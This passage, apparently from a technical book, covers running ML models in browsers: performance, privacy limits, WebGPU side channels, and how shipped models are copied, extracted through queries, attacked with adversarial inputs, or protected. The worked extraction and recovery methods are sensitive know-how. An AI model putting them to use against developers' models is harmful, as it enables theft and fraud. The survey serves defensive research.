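One billion weights at 4 bits each occupy about 0.5 GB, which takes 80 seconds to download at 50 megabits a second. At 16 bits each, they would occupy 2 GB and take more than five minutes to download. The 4-bit file also includes the scales needed to decode the quantized weights. If every 32 weights share one 16-bit scale, for example, the scales add about 0.06 GB.

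Few visitors will wait 80 seconds twice, so the page can have the browser cache the model. The next visit then skips the download, unless the visitor has cleared the cache or the browser has deleted the file to free disk space. In the early days, even small models took time to prepare. *Moving Deep Learning into Web Browser* found in 2019 that loading a model took longer than running it.

Next, the page creates a session, the object that holds a model ready for use. ONNX Runtime Web parses, checks and optimizes the graph, as ONNX Runtime does outside a browser. If it uses the GPU, the browser must also compile the shaders on the visitor's device, because the developer can't know in advance what hardware the visitor has. This makes the first run slower, but the runtime keeps the compiled shaders for later runs.

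The page's JavaScript must first prepare the photograph for the model. Suppose the model expects 224 × 224 pixels with three colours each, or 150,528 numbers. The script shrinks the photograph to that size and reads its pixels. The browser supplies each pixel as four whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green, blue and transparency. The script drops the transparency, scales the other values as the developer did in training, and puts them in the order the model expects. A mistake in any of these steps can make the model's answers wrong, even if the model was converted perfectly.

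The page passes the numbers to the session, which runs the graph and returns, say, 1,000 scores. The page's JavaScript then finds the highest score, looks up its label and displays "bicycle".

Microsoft leaves the page's developer to convert inputs and outputs, which affects safety checks too. The developer of the skin classifier from the previous section could replace its missing darkness test by measuring brightness in JavaScript before running the model. That would protect ordinary visitors, but anyone who copied the model file would get the classifier without the check, because the check would be in the page.

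### Speed compared with installed programs

In 2019, *Moving Deep Learning into Web Browser* compared TensorFlow.js with the installed version of TensorFlow. On computers without a separate graphics card, TensorFlow.js running on the processor's built-in GPU was faster than TensorFlow running on the CPU. For those tasks, the speedup from using a GPU outweighed the slowdown from running in a browser.

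More recent tests have moved to language models. Maczan (2026), in *Characterizing WebGPU Dispatch Overhead for LLM Inference Across Four GPU Vendors*, measured two small versions of Qwen2.5, with about 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. In the browser they ran on WebLLM, a library for running language models with WebGPU. These are the speeds in tokens per second, next to PyTorch running as an installed program on the same computers:

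| Computer | Program | Bits per weight | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows laptop, Nvidia GPU | Chrome | 4 | 51.1 | 45.7 |
| Windows laptop, Nvidia GPU | Firefox | 4 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Windows laptop, Nvidia GPU | PyTorch | 32 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| MacBook Air, M2 | Chrome | 4 | 46.4 | 36.0 |
| MacBook Air, M2 | Safari | 4 | 41.7 | 29.7 |
| MacBook Air, M2 | Firefox | 4 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
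| MacBook Air, M2 | PyTorch | 16 | 47.8 | 20.6 |

The table doesn't measure how much a browser slows a model down, because Chrome and the installed program didn't run the same models. Chrome appears faster in three of the four comparisons, but the processor has to read nearly all the weights to produce each token, and a 4-bit model has a quarter as much data to read as a 16-bit one. The browser runs also stopped after only seven tokens, which Maczan warns is too short for a reliable measurement. Even so, the results show that Chrome and Safari can generate text with a small language model faster than most people read.

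Maczan measured how long it takes to hand the GPU one piece of work, called a dispatch. WebGPU has to validate each dispatch to stop malicious pages from misusing the GPU. A dispatch took about 33 microseconds in Chrome on a Linux desktop, 32 in Safari and 59 to 67 in Chrome on a Windows laptop. The equivalent with CUDA took about 7 microseconds, although that measurement varied a lot.

These delays are tiny, but a language model needs hundreds of dispatches per token. Maczan's WebGPU program needed 876 for the smaller model. Merging steps, for example turning six operations into one, cut this to 564 and raised the speed by 53%, with almost no change in arithmetic. At 33 microseconds each, 564 dispatches still take about 19 milliseconds per token. *Dispatch Overhead, Not Kernel Quality* (2026), published four months later, identifies the same bottleneck.

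ONNX Runtime did poorly in this comparison. On a desktop with an RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card, a development version of its WebGPU backend produced 13.1 tokens a second, slightly fewer than the 13.7 PyTorch produced on the desktop's ordinary processor. Both used 32-bit weights, and ONNX Runtime ran outside the browser. Maczan's program ran at almost the same speed as ONNX Runtime before merging operations, which suggests that ONNX Runtime was slow because of the number of dispatches. A later version may well have fixed this.

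Firefox was slow for another reason. One dispatch followed by a wait for its result took 103 milliseconds on the Mac, compared with a quarter of a millisecond in Safari. A language model has to wait like this once per token, because it needs each token before it can start the next. That would limit Firefox to about 9.7 tokens a second whatever the model's size, and Maczan measured 9.6 for both models. The pattern looks like a deliberate limit, but Maczan did not check Firefox's source code.

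Downing (2026) reports in *Modder gets Nvidia's DLSS 5 working in a web browser using WebGPU* that a hobbyist moved Nvidia's software for redrawing game graphics with a neural network into a 147 MB web page. The port works on Macs and on other makers' GPUs, but it takes two seconds per image. A game running at 30 images a second allows only 33 milliseconds for each, so the port is about 60 times too slow for play. Still, it shows that a model made for one company's hardware may end up running on other hardware.

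### The case for running models on the visitor's device

Privacy is the most common reason for accepting these limits. When Delphi 2M, the disease model introduced earlier, runs in the browser, its operator doesn't receive visitors' medical histories. If it ran on a server, an employee of the operator could read the histories, a hacker could steal them and a court could demand them.

Running the model locally also saves the developer the cost of inference servers, which matters most for free services. The developer still has to pay for distribution. Sending a 0.5 GB model to a million new visitors takes 500 terabytes of downloads, and caching only helps when visitors return. But the developer pays only for downloads, not for each use of the model. The model can also answer without a round trip over the network, and if the browser has stored both the page and the model, it works offline, so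 a nurse could use it in a village with no connection.

*The Web-CLI* (2026) describes video tools, speech recognition and language models that run in web pages. It argues that applications handling sensitive data should work this way by default, because only this design makes privacy "a technical guarantee rather than a policy promise".

#### Can the page still send the data away?

When a web page runs a model that predicts diseases from a visitor's medical history, the page's JavaScript reads the history before the model does, and one extra instruction could send it to a server. The browser's sandbox won't prevent this, because a page is allowed to transmit whatever the visitor types into it. Scripts from other companies, such as those for advertising or visitor statistics, often have the same access as the page's own code. The model's answer needs protection too, because a list of diseases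 the visitor is likely to develop may be more sensitive than the history they typed in.

Visitors can check some of this. Browsers have tools that list every request a page makes, and a page that still gives answers after the visitor disconnects from the internet doesn't need a server for inference. When a model runs on a server, visitors have no similar way to check what happens to their data.

Neither check is conclusive, though. A dishonest page could save the history and send it once the connection returns, or hide it in a request that looks routine. The website can also change its code at any time, or serve different code to one person, so an expert who inspected the page last week can't vouch for what it loads today. That makes a web page harder to check than an installed program, which stays the same until someone updates it.

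Honest developers can make a page easier to trust by publishing its source code, leaving out other companies' scripts and setting a content security policy, which lists the servers the page may contact. The browser enforces this list, which helps if an attacker slips a script into the page. It helps less against the site's owner, who writes the list. Integrity checks detect only whether a file has changed since the developer approved it.

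Even a page that does what it claims reveals a little about its visitors. Whoever runs the server that supplies the model can see the visitor's internet address, the time, and the model requested. This hardly matters for a photo filter, but a request for a model that screens for a particular disease may reveal something about the visitor's health.

The claim in *The Web-CLI* is therefore too strong for an ordinary website. Running the model locally protects visitors well against leaks from an honest operator's servers, because their data isn't there. If the operator is dishonest, visitors still depend on its promise not to collect their data, although a breach is easier to detect than if the model ran on a server.

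### What the sandbox contains

Browsers run each page in a sandbox because any page may be hostile. The sandbox stops the page from accessing the visitor's files, running other programs or reading what another website has displayed. WebAssembly code can only use its own block of memory. For WebGPU, the browser rejects shaders that break the rules and prevents the rest from reading outside the memory assigned to them. A page that runs a model gets no more access to the computer than any other page, though it uses the processor and GPU more.

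These protections depend on the software that translates shaders for the GPU. The browser translates a WGSL shader into a form that the operating system's graphics interface accepts, and the GPU's driver, the software that controls the chip, translates that into machine code. Drivers are large and differ between devices. A bug in the browser or driver could still let a shader that passed every check read or overwrite the wrong memory. Browser makers reduce the danger by running GPU work in a separate, restricted process, so an attacker who exploits such a bug doesn't immediately control the computer.

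WebNN exposes still more of the operating system, because the browser passes a page's graph to machine-learning software that may never have had to handle input from strangers. Chromestatus calls this the main security risk. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome and Edge, uses the same kind of restricted process and fuzz testing, in which a program feeds the software many odd inputs to see what breaks. WebNN gives an attacker less freedom than WebGPU does, because a page can only combine a fixed set of operations and can't write its own shaders.

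#### Side channels

A web page can sometimes learn about other pages without breaking any of the sandbox's rules. Programs share the GPU, and one program's work affects how quickly another's finishes. An effect like this that leaks information is called a side channel. *WebGPU-SPY* (Ferguson, 2024) used WebGPU on Intel's built-in graphics to observe how other pages used the GPU's cache, a small, fast memory. The attack identified which of 100 popular websites the victim was viewing with 90% precision. *What Browsers Do in the Shaders* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) notes that Giner and colleagues automated WebGPU cache attacks across desktop GPUs from several makers, so the problem is not limited to Intel.

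Santos-Grueiro found a different leak that matters for pages that run models. A shader takes longer to compile when no compiled copy exists, so a page can time the compilation to estimate whether the computer has compiled that shader before. On a Windows computer with an AMD GPU, this method scored 0.986 within one page and 0.948 across different websites, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Between two tabs of the same website, it scored only 0.545. Santos-Grueiro could not tell which layer of software kept the compiled copies, and the tests used artificial shaders, not real sites.

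If the leak works on real sites, a site's operator might be able to tell that a visitor has recently used a certain application. A medical page would be easier to recognise if its model needs unusual shaders than if hundreds of other models use the same ones. The operator would learn only that related code had probably run, not the visitor's medical history.

WebGPU can also reveal activity outside the browser. On an Apple M1, a web page could tell whether an installed program was using the GPU, with a score of 0.946 out of 1. The same classifier scored at most 0.695 when Santos-Grueiro shuffled the labels, so chance doesn't explain the result. The program was again artificial, and the page learned only whether it was busy.

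Browser makers could give pages less precise clocks, but this would help only with some leaks. On the M1, coarser timing reduced the score for detecting compiled shaders across browsers from 0.718 to 0.512, close to guessing, but the page that detected the busy GPU was already using coarse timing. For shaders, a better remedy would be to keep each website's compiled copies separate. In a simulation on Windows, this cut the score from 0.994 to 0.606 and added about 6 milliseconds to compilation, a small delay for a page that takes a minute to download its model. The simulation was based on only two recordings.

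#### Fingerprinting

Fingerprinting means recognising a browser by its characteristics, without cookies or a login. Santos-Grueiro asked volunteers to run a set of WebGPU tests and obtained usable results from 1,095 browsers. The device information that WebGPU reports before doing any work divided the browsers into 122 groups, the largest with 168 members. When the tests also ran and timed shaders, no two browsers gave the same results.

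Timings vary from one run to the next, so only 57 of the 80 browsers that returned produced exactly the same WebGPU fingerprint every time. Older methods, which use details such as screen size and fonts, had already told 1,091 of the 1,095 apart. WebGPU adds little to these methods, but it adds more for a tracker that knows only the browser and operating system.

Fingerprinting slightly weakens the privacy case for local models. A page can keep a user's medical history on their computer and still recognise them on their next visit. Running a model also gives the page a good reason to use the GPU heavily, which makes any fingerprinting harder to notice.

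#### Using the visitor's hardware

A page can use a visitor's GPU without asking permission, even for work that doesn't benefit the visitor. It could mine cryptocurrency, or run a model on jobs that the site's owner sells to someone else. A GPU that draws 100 watts for an hour uses 0.1 kilowatt-hours, which costs one visitor a few cents. A site with a million visitor-hours a month could use 100,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity that its visitors pay for. Visitors might notice only a noisy fan and a battery that runs down quickly.

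There was little sign of this on popular sites in 2026. Santos-Grueiro tried to load the 10,000 most visited sites, and 7,477 loaded. Only 56 of those contained or used any WebGPU code, and none ran a shader while the page loaded. In half of the 56, the WebGPU code was close to code of the kind fingerprinting scripts use. The program that visited the sites didn't click on anything or log in, so it would have missed pages that start work later, including honest ones that load a model when the visitor presses a button.

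Browser makers can't easily block the abuse without also hurting legitimate pages, since mining and inference both consist of long runs of ordinary arithmetic. Maczan suggests that Firefox's slow dispatches may discourage mining and fingerprinting. They also limit a language model in Firefox to fewer than ten tokens a second.

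## From 2019: how easily shipped models can be copied

Most of what researchers know about copying shipped models comes from Android apps. An app with its own model resembles a web page that runs one, because the developer hands over the whole file and the device's owner can look for it. Phones are a slightly harder case, since the model sits inside an app package, often under an uninformative name. Xu and colleagues were the first to show, in 2019, that they could pull unprotected models out of apps, according to Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on phone models. (The title is short for "systematization of knowledge".)

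### Unprotected and badly protected models on phones

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, scanned 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. They found models in 1,468 of them, about 3%. In 602 of those (41%), the models had no protection. Anyone could get them by downloading the app and unpacking it, which is about as easy as opening a ZIP file.

To tell whether a model was encrypted, their program measured the file's entropy, which describes how evenly the file uses the 256 possible values of a byte:

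entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of bytes that have a given value, and the sum runs over all 256 values. If a file uses every value equally often, each p is 1/256 and the entropy is 8, the maximum. Encrypted data looks random, so its entropy is very close to 8. Most unencrypted models scored between 3.5 and 7.5, and the program's threshold was 7.99. It counted only encryption as protection. Some developers had scrambled the names inside their models, which doesn't stop anyone from running a copy.

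In the two Chinese stores, 59% and 66% of the apps with models encrypted them, compared with 26% on Google Play.

Encryption has a weak point, because the app must decrypt the model before running it, which leaves an unencrypted copy in the phone's memory. Sun and colleagues picked 82 apps that seemed to have encrypted models and tried to read the decrypted versions from memory on their own phones. They got the model to run in only 29 of the apps, often because the others required a local phone number or bank account. They recovered it from 18 of the 29, which is 62%, though the paper says 66%. Since developers often use the same models, the models from those 18 apps affected 347 apps, about two in five of all the apps with encrypted models.

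The 62% is a rough guide at best. The sample is small, and the researchers chose the Chinese apps partly because their models were popular. But they used standard tools and kept the attack simple, so a more skilled attacker would probably have recovered more.

A copied model can be hard to use because the file may not include instructions for preparing the input or interpreting the outputs. In *DEMISTIFY*, Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by also finding the app code that works with the model. Their tool then generated scripts that ran the model through that code. It worked for 1,250 of 1,511 top apps from Google Play (82.73%). The method seems to run the model through a modified app. That would be enough for someone who just wants the model's outputs for free, but a competitor would need more to build the model into a new product.

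### Do the published attacks work outside the laboratory?

Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, another survey with the same short title, tried to rerun published attacks. Their list of 25 attacks breaks down as follows:

| Where the attacker gets the model | Attacks | With public code | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| App files or the device's memory | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Signals in the hardware, such as power use, timing and memory traffic | 14 | 3 | 2 |
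| Answers to queries | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The researchers reproduced only eight of the 25, mainly because most teams never published their code. When they tried representative attacks on real models, the results were sometimes worse than the original papers reported, and the attacks could take a lot of computation and power. They describe this as a gap between research and practice.

The gap is much wider for the elaborate attacks than for the simple ones. An attacker who measures a chip's power use may learn only the order of a network's layers, while someone who unpacks an app gets the whole model file. All three of the file and memory attacks with public code worked. The survey therefore offers little reassurance to developers who ship unencrypted models.

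Huang and colleagues also call model stealing "far from trivial", but their reason is that some developers use their own encryption or machine-learning software. Deng, Chen and colleagues studied 245 app models and found only eight that used private software. Another 60 were encrypted, and the remaining 177 had no protection and used public frameworks.

### Newer measurements

The most detailed recent study, *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026), collected 1,137 of Apple's own model files and bundles from the software of iPhones, iPads, Macs and Apple TVs. These models come with the operating system and do jobs such as filtering text messages and predicting when a battery will finish charging. The researchers could read learned weights in 368 of the 1,137 (32%) without decrypting anything.

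That figure counts copies on different devices separately, so it isn't a share of distinct models. It also depends on an automatic test, which for compiled models sampled each weight file and checked whether the bytes made sense as 32-bit numbers. The test may have missed weights stored in other forms. It may also have counted some files wrongly, since 43 of the 281 files that passed did so on samples where every number was the same.

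The lack of a public decompiler for Apple's compiled format gave only partial protection. Agyemang and colleagues examined 855 compiled bundles and converted 155 into a form that Apple's ordinary developer tools could load and run. Apple declined the team's three reports on other issues, a crash and two leaks of internal information, because it did not consider them security problems. The team did not report the readable weights, so Apple's view of those is unknown.

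Copying a safety filter is more worrying. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) copied the model Google uses to detect nudity in images on Android phones, then made it misclassify images. All three work for Skyld AI, which appears to have a commercial interest in model protection, but their result fits the other evidence.

Older counts may also have missed many apps, because they searched for known keywords. *LLMAID* (Liu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to interpret the names of software components and found more than twice as many AI apps as a keyword search did. Some of those apps only contact a model on a server, though, so they contain no model file to copy.

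### Models served by websites

Nobody seems to have published a similar count of how many websites serve models and how many encrypt them. *Anatomizing Deep Learning Inference in Web Browsers* (2024) tested nine models on 50 types of PC and 20 types of mobile device, but it measured speed, memory use and the user's experience. Santos-Grueiro's crawl looked only for WebGPU, so it would have missed a model that runs on WebAssembly.

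It is much clearer how easily models can be copied. *Towards Preserving Server-Side Privacy of On-Device Models* (Atrey, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) assumes that users can access a model in a web page with the browser's own inspection tools. A web page has to give the browser the model's address, whereas an attacker copying a model from a phone app first has to work out which file it is. Sun and colleagues checked 100 apps by hand and found 24 whose model files followed no clear naming convention.

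ONNX's public format also makes a copied model easier to use. Someone who copies a file made for a company's private software may first have to work out how to read and run it. The web page's JavaScript shows how to prepare the model's input and interpret its output, unless the developer has made the code hard to read or does some of this work on a server.

A website can encrypt its model, but the page must still decrypt it on the visitor's computer. Sun and colleagues found a similar arrangement in an app for reading printed text. The app ran its model in a WebView, a browser window inside an app, and used encrypted JavaScript to decrypt the model there. Their usual method failed, but they found the model by searching the app's memory. This is only one app, but it is the closest any of these studies came to testing protection in a browser.

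The percentages from phones can't be applied directly to the web, because the 41% describes what app developers chose to do around 2020, and web developers may choose differently. Many web developers publish demonstrations or research tools that they are happy for people to copy. The phone studies are still relevant, because if an ordinary attacker can recover a model from a compiled app, it is even easier to copy the same model from a web page that sends it unencrypted.

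### Copying a model by asking it questions

If the model stays on a server, a thief has to work from its answers. For very simple models this can be surprisingly effective. Take logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability p. With two inputs, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

where log is the natural logarithm. Suppose the server returns p = 0.622 when both inputs are 0. The left side is then about 0.5, so b = 0.5. If changing x₁ to 1 gives p = 0.924, the left side is 2.5 and w₁ must be 2. If changing x₂ to 1 instead gives p = 0.378, the left side is −0.5 and w₂ must be −1. Three questions have revealed the whole model, apart from rounding. A model with 100 inputs would need 101.

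Tramèr, Zhang and Juels (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, made near-perfect copies of several kinds of model this way or with related methods, and demonstrated their attacks on the online services of Amazon and BigML. The neural networks among their targets were tiny by current standards. Leaving the probabilities out of the answers made copying harder but did not prevent it.

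A large network has too many weights, combined in too complicated a way, to be solved with such equations, so a thief usually collects many questions and the model's answers and trains a substitute on them. Liang and Li (2023) retested this approach on commercial services in *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, and many of their results contradicted earlier ones. A success rate from one service or year may therefore not hold for another.

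A substitute model trained on the original's answers is likely to be least accurate on inputs unlike those the thief sent. If someone copies a skin classifier by sending it 10,000 well-lit photographs, the substitute may do well on similar photographs and badly on dark ones. A copy of the ONNX file gives the same answers as the original on both kinds, apart from small numerical differences between computers. Copying the file also takes only one download, while sending 10,000 queries costs money and may attract the developer's attention.

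People can sometimes use a model without paying even when it stays on a server. *LM-Scout* (2025) examined 181 Android apps that use language models and found that 127 did not properly restrict access to the models. In many cases, an attacker could get unlimited use by running a script. The developer can end this abuse by fixing the access controls, but can't do the same once someone has a copy of the model file.

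### What a copy is worth

#### Free use

A thief who would otherwise have bought the model saves the price. Sun and colleagues report that Face++, a Chinese seller of face-recognition software, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that works offline on any number of devices. The seller cannot count the devices under such a licence, so it may never notice a stolen copy.

They also estimated the cost of building such a model from scratch at $772,040: about $9,000 to label 750,000 images, $725,000 to employ five engineers for a year, and $38,040 for storage and computing. Salaries make up 94% of this, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how many people the work takes and for how long. A developer who adapts a public model in two weeks would have much less to lose.

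These figures show a motive for theft, but there is little evidence of how often it happens. The best evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who found 60 cases of different companies using the same model licence, including one licence that 12 companies shared. They consider illegal use likely. Of the 12 vendors the researchers contacted, five replied. One had not known that its models could leak, another had not known what harm a leak could do, and two said they had no practical way to prevent leaks.

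#### Retraining

A thief may want to adapt a stolen model, for example by training a face recogniser on new faces. Files made for phones often can't be trained directly, because the software that runs them doesn't calculate the gradients that training needs. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, tried to convert 244 models from Android apps from TensorFlow Lite, Google's format for phones, into PyTorch, where they could be trained. They used ONNX as the intermediate format.

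Existing converters converted only 16 of the 244 models. Many of the others failed because the phone versions contained quantized numbers or special operators with no trainable equivalent. Zhou and colleagues wrote a tool, REOM, that removes or translates these parts, and it converted 92.6% of the models. The converted models gave nearly the same outputs as the originals in most cases.

Someone who copies an ONNX file from a website already has the intermediate format and can skip the first half of this process. Quantization may still be an obstacle, but it doesn't hide the weights, because the file includes the scale and zero point needed to decode them.

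#### Information about the business

A model can also reveal how a company treats its customers. Atrey and colleagues give the example of a bank whose website uses a model to choose a financial offer for each visitor. The bank expects visitors to see only their own offer, but someone with the model can run it on thousands of invented customers and see what each would get.

They tested this with ONNX models trained on data from a telecommunications company. When they knew which inputs the model used, random guesses recovered every possible offer in about 1.5 seconds. When they also had to try 1,000 irrelevant inputs, this took 55 seconds. Neither delay is much of an obstacle to an attacker, and the company can't limit the number of attempts because the model runs offline.

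#### Better-aimed adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. White-box access helps because it shows which changes matter. Imagine a simple model that multiplies each of a photograph's 150,528 numbers by a weight and adds up the results, and suppose every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. If someone changes each number by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.004. If they know the weights, they can choose the direction of each change so that all the effects add up:

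150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 1.5

The changes are equally small in both cases, but the second moves the score almost 400 times as far. Real networks are more complicated, so the attacker uses gradients to find the direction instead of reading it from individual weights.

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, found that attackers often need more than the model itself. They collected 245 distinct models from 62,583 apps and tried well-known attack methods, which worked directly on only 16 models (6.53%). Most research assumes that the attacker knows what the input and output mean, but in an app this information is in the surrounding code. The researchers built a tool to extract it, and the number of models they could attack rose to 116 (47.35%). About 30% of the models did something other than classify images or detect objects,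 and the study did not focus on those, which may partly explain why the attacks failed on so many.

Zhou and colleagues measured how much the gradients help an attacker. Earlier attacks on phone models used a similar public model as a stand-in and succeeded 10.23% of the time. Attacks using the converted models succeeded 89.03% of the time, even though they changed the input a hundred times less. The studies used different models and tests, so 6.53%, 47.35% and 89.03% are not evidence of a steady improvement. Together, the studies suggest that an attacker does best with both the weights and the code around them, both of which an ordinary web page supplies.

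An attacker who can fool a copy of a model on their own computer may still have no way to cause harm, because, as Huang and colleagues point out, phone users normally control which images their own models receive. This is much less of a problem when the user is the attacker. Sun and colleagues found that 872 of their apps, 59% of those with models, used liveness detection, which checks that the camera is pointed at a real person and not, say, a photograph. Banks and lenders use such checks to verify applicants, and a fraudster applying for a loan in someone else's name controls the camera.

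### How many shipped models are already public?

Many developers use models that anyone can download. If a website runs an unmodified public image classifier, a visitor who copies it gains nothing. Deng and colleagues note that app developers like to take models from TensorFlow Hub, Google's collection of free models. They found 960 models in 568 apps, but only 245 were distinct, so about three quarters were duplicates.

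Companies also sell the same model to many customers, so we can't conclude that three quarters of the models were public. Only 22% of the encrypted models that Sun and colleagues found were unique to one app. The most common one, a liveness detector whose name points to the Chinese company SenseTime, appeared in 81 apps. About half of the models they extracted belonged to commercial suppliers. Neither study counted how many models were public, so the objection is plausible but hard to quantify.

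Many models also fall in between. In transfer learning, a developer starts with a public model and trains it further on private data. A thief gains nothing by copying the public part, but the additional training may have used medical images or customer records that nobody else has.

An app's model can be easier to attack if it was built from a public one. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, *Smart App Attack*, in which researchers identified the public models behind apps that used transfer learning and prepared adversarial inputs on close imitations. The inputs fooled 38 of the 53 apps.

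## From 2020: attempts to protect a model on the user's device

A model on a visitor's computer has to run there, which limits most attempts to protect it. Since about 2020, researchers have tried several methods, mainly for phone apps. The most effective ones need either special hardware, which web pages can't use, or a server.

### Encrypting the file

Encryption scrambles a file with a key, a secret number needed to unscramble it. Nayan and colleagues note in their survey that Samsung and Apple both offer encryption for models in apps. The app comes with the encrypted file, decrypts it when the user needs the model, and passes the decrypted model to the runtime.

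The key and the decrypted weights therefore both have to be on the device. Some developers have shipped the key in the same package as the model. A server could send the key only to users who log in, but anyone who can run the model still receives the key. Adding more layers of encryption doesn't help, because they all have to be removed before inference. Sun and colleagues' tool recovered models from memory despite three layers of encryption.

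Later tools find the decrypted copy more often. In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 21 encrypted models from apps on Google Play. Sun and colleagues' method recovered 7 of them. The newer method, which also follows the function calls an app makes during inference to fill in missing descriptions of the model's inputs and outputs, recovered 19. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the 66% success rate Sun and colleagues reported understated what a determined attacker can do.

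Encryption is still useful against casual copying. An attacker who reads models from memory has to run each app and make it use its model, which is slow work for thousands of apps. Nayan and colleagues consider even traditional encryption highly effective against copying on that scale. They also describe MMGuard, which adds an input to the model for a secret token. Without the token the model gives wrong answers, but the app has to supply it every time, so a thief can look for the token too.

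A web page can use encryption, since browsers have built-in functions for it. The page's script then has to hand the decrypted model to ONNX Runtime Web as an ordinary array of bytes, and the visitor can inspect that array with the browser's debugging tools. (Signing the file wouldn't keep it secret either, because a signature only shows whether someone has changed it.)

### Obfuscating the graph

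Obfuscation makes a model hard to understand but leaves it working. *ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) combines five methods for models in TensorFlow Lite format. The tool replaces the names of operators with meaningless ones, such as "Tozwyu" for a convolution. It moves the weights out of the model file and into the runtime's code, and disguises the structure of the network. It also adds false connections and extra layers that don't affect the model's output.

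An ordinary runtime can't execute the resulting model, so the tool also builds a customised one that can interpret "Tozwyu". In tests on 10 models, this took almost no extra time and about 20% more storage. It defeated the model-reading tools the researchers tried.

Those tools worked on files, but an attacker can instead watch the customised runtime execute each operator and see its inputs and outputs. *DynaMO* (2024) describes this weakness and addresses it by coupling operators, so that one uses altered weights to produce a wrong intermediate result and a later one corrects it. As a much simplified example, suppose one operator multiplies by 3 and the next by 5, so that an input of 2 becomes 6 and then 30. The developer could ship the weights 12 and 1.25 instead. An attacker would then see an intermediate result of 24 instead of 6, but the final result would still be 30.

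The example also shows that a thief who copies both operators doesn't need to know about the 3 and the 5, because 12 and 1.25 work just as well. An obfuscated model must still give correct answers to legitimate users, so it also gives them to a thief who copies it together with its runtime. Obfuscation makes it harder to convert a model, retrain it or aim adversarial inputs at it, but does much less to stop someone who only wants to use it for free.

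A developer could do something similar for a web page by compiling custom operators into a WebAssembly build of ONNX Runtime. Neither ModelObfuscator nor DynaMO was designed for browsers, so the overhead in a browser is unknown. Obfuscation would probably be weaker with WebGPU, because the browser receives the shaders as readable text.

### Running the model in protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) moves decryption and inference into an area that the device's owner can't read. In Intel's version, SGX, a protected program is called an enclave, and the processor encrypts its memory so that even the operating system can't read it. The processor can also certify which code is in an enclave, a step called remote attestation. This lets a developer's server check that it is sending the decryption key to the real program and not an imitation.

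Early enclaves had very little memory. On the machine used in *Privado* (2018), an enclave had about 90 MB. Slowdowns reached 90.4%, mostly for models that didn't fit in that memory, because the processor had to keep encrypting pieces of memory, moving them out and fetching them back. One model ran 27.4% faster inside the enclave than outside it.

#### InferONNX: an ONNX model in small pieces

*InferONNX* (Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis, 2025) gets around the enclave memory limit by splitting the ONNX graph into parts. An enclave on the test computer had about 100 MB of memory. The runtime and its supporting software used 59 MB, leaving about 41 MB for the model. The largest model tested, EfficientNet V2, is a 451 MB file.

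They first measured how long each operator takes inside and outside the enclave. Any operator that runs at least 12 times slower inside gets a part of its own. The program then works backwards from the graph's last operator, adding operators to a part until the next one wouldn't fit. It encrypts the parts and stores them on disk. For each request, the enclave loads, decrypts and runs each part in turn, passing the result to the next.

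EfficientNet V2 needed 77 parts and SqueezeNet, a 4.8 MB model, needed three. File size is a poor guide to the number of parts. DenseNet121 is 31 MB and needed 31 parts, whereas Inception V3 is almost three times as large and needed 23.

The overhead depends on whether loading the model is counted. With the whole model already in memory, EfficientNet V2 ran 3.65 times slower in the enclave than outside it, taking about 4.6 seconds instead of 1.26. The other large models ran 2.15 to 2.38 times slower. Loading and decrypting a large model from disk for every request made it another 3.84 to 6.2 times slower, which the paper's "maximum overhead" of 3.65 seems to leave out. If the 6.2 belongs to EfficientNet V2, as seems likely, one answer took about 28 seconds. Splitting the model into parts made it 4.04 times faster, which would bring that down to 7 seconds. The two smallest models gained almost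 nothing from splitting.

Partitioning can't help when a single operator is too large for the enclave, and it helps less when later parts need many results from earlier ones. The tests used only SGX's first version. The second version offers more memory but only partial protection against physical attacks, which matter when the attacker owns the computer. Intel has since left SGX out of its newer consumer processors, so SGX is now mostly an option for servers.

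Arm, whose processor designs most phones use, has a newer system that protects a whole virtual machine, known as a realm. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) reports that running a model in a realm increased the total number of processor instructions by 17% to 22%. The added delay on a real phone may differ.

These figures look much better than the slowdown of up to 50 times that *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) gives for running a whole model in a TEE, mainly because the two papers make different comparisons. InferONNX was tested on an ordinary processor with and without protection, while *No Privacy Left Outside* considers a model that would otherwise run on a GPU, which most TEEs can't use. It puts calculation in a TEE at about 30 times slower than on a GPU. A developer therefore loses much less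 speed if the model runs well enough on a CPU than if it needs a GPU.

#### What leaks from a TEE

A TEE hides the contents of memory, but an attacker may still see which parts of memory a program uses and when. Microsoft's *ONNX Runtime* page summarises an experiment on SGX in which an attacker used these patterns to classify encrypted inputs, with 97% accuracy in one test and 71% in another. On a user's device the inputs are not secret, but the survey by Nayan and colleagues lists several attacks that reconstruct a network's architecture from similar signals. InferONNX handles one session at a time partly to make such attacks harder. An enclave also has to return answers, and a thief can still use those answers to train a substitute model.

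A web page can't use a TEE on the visitor's device. Browsers have no function for starting an enclave, and a page's scripts, WebAssembly and shaders run in ordinary memory. Some browsers use protected hardware to play films, but that interface handles only video and audio. A page could send the visitor's data to an enclave on a server, which would protect the data from the server's operator, but the model would no longer run on the visitor's device.

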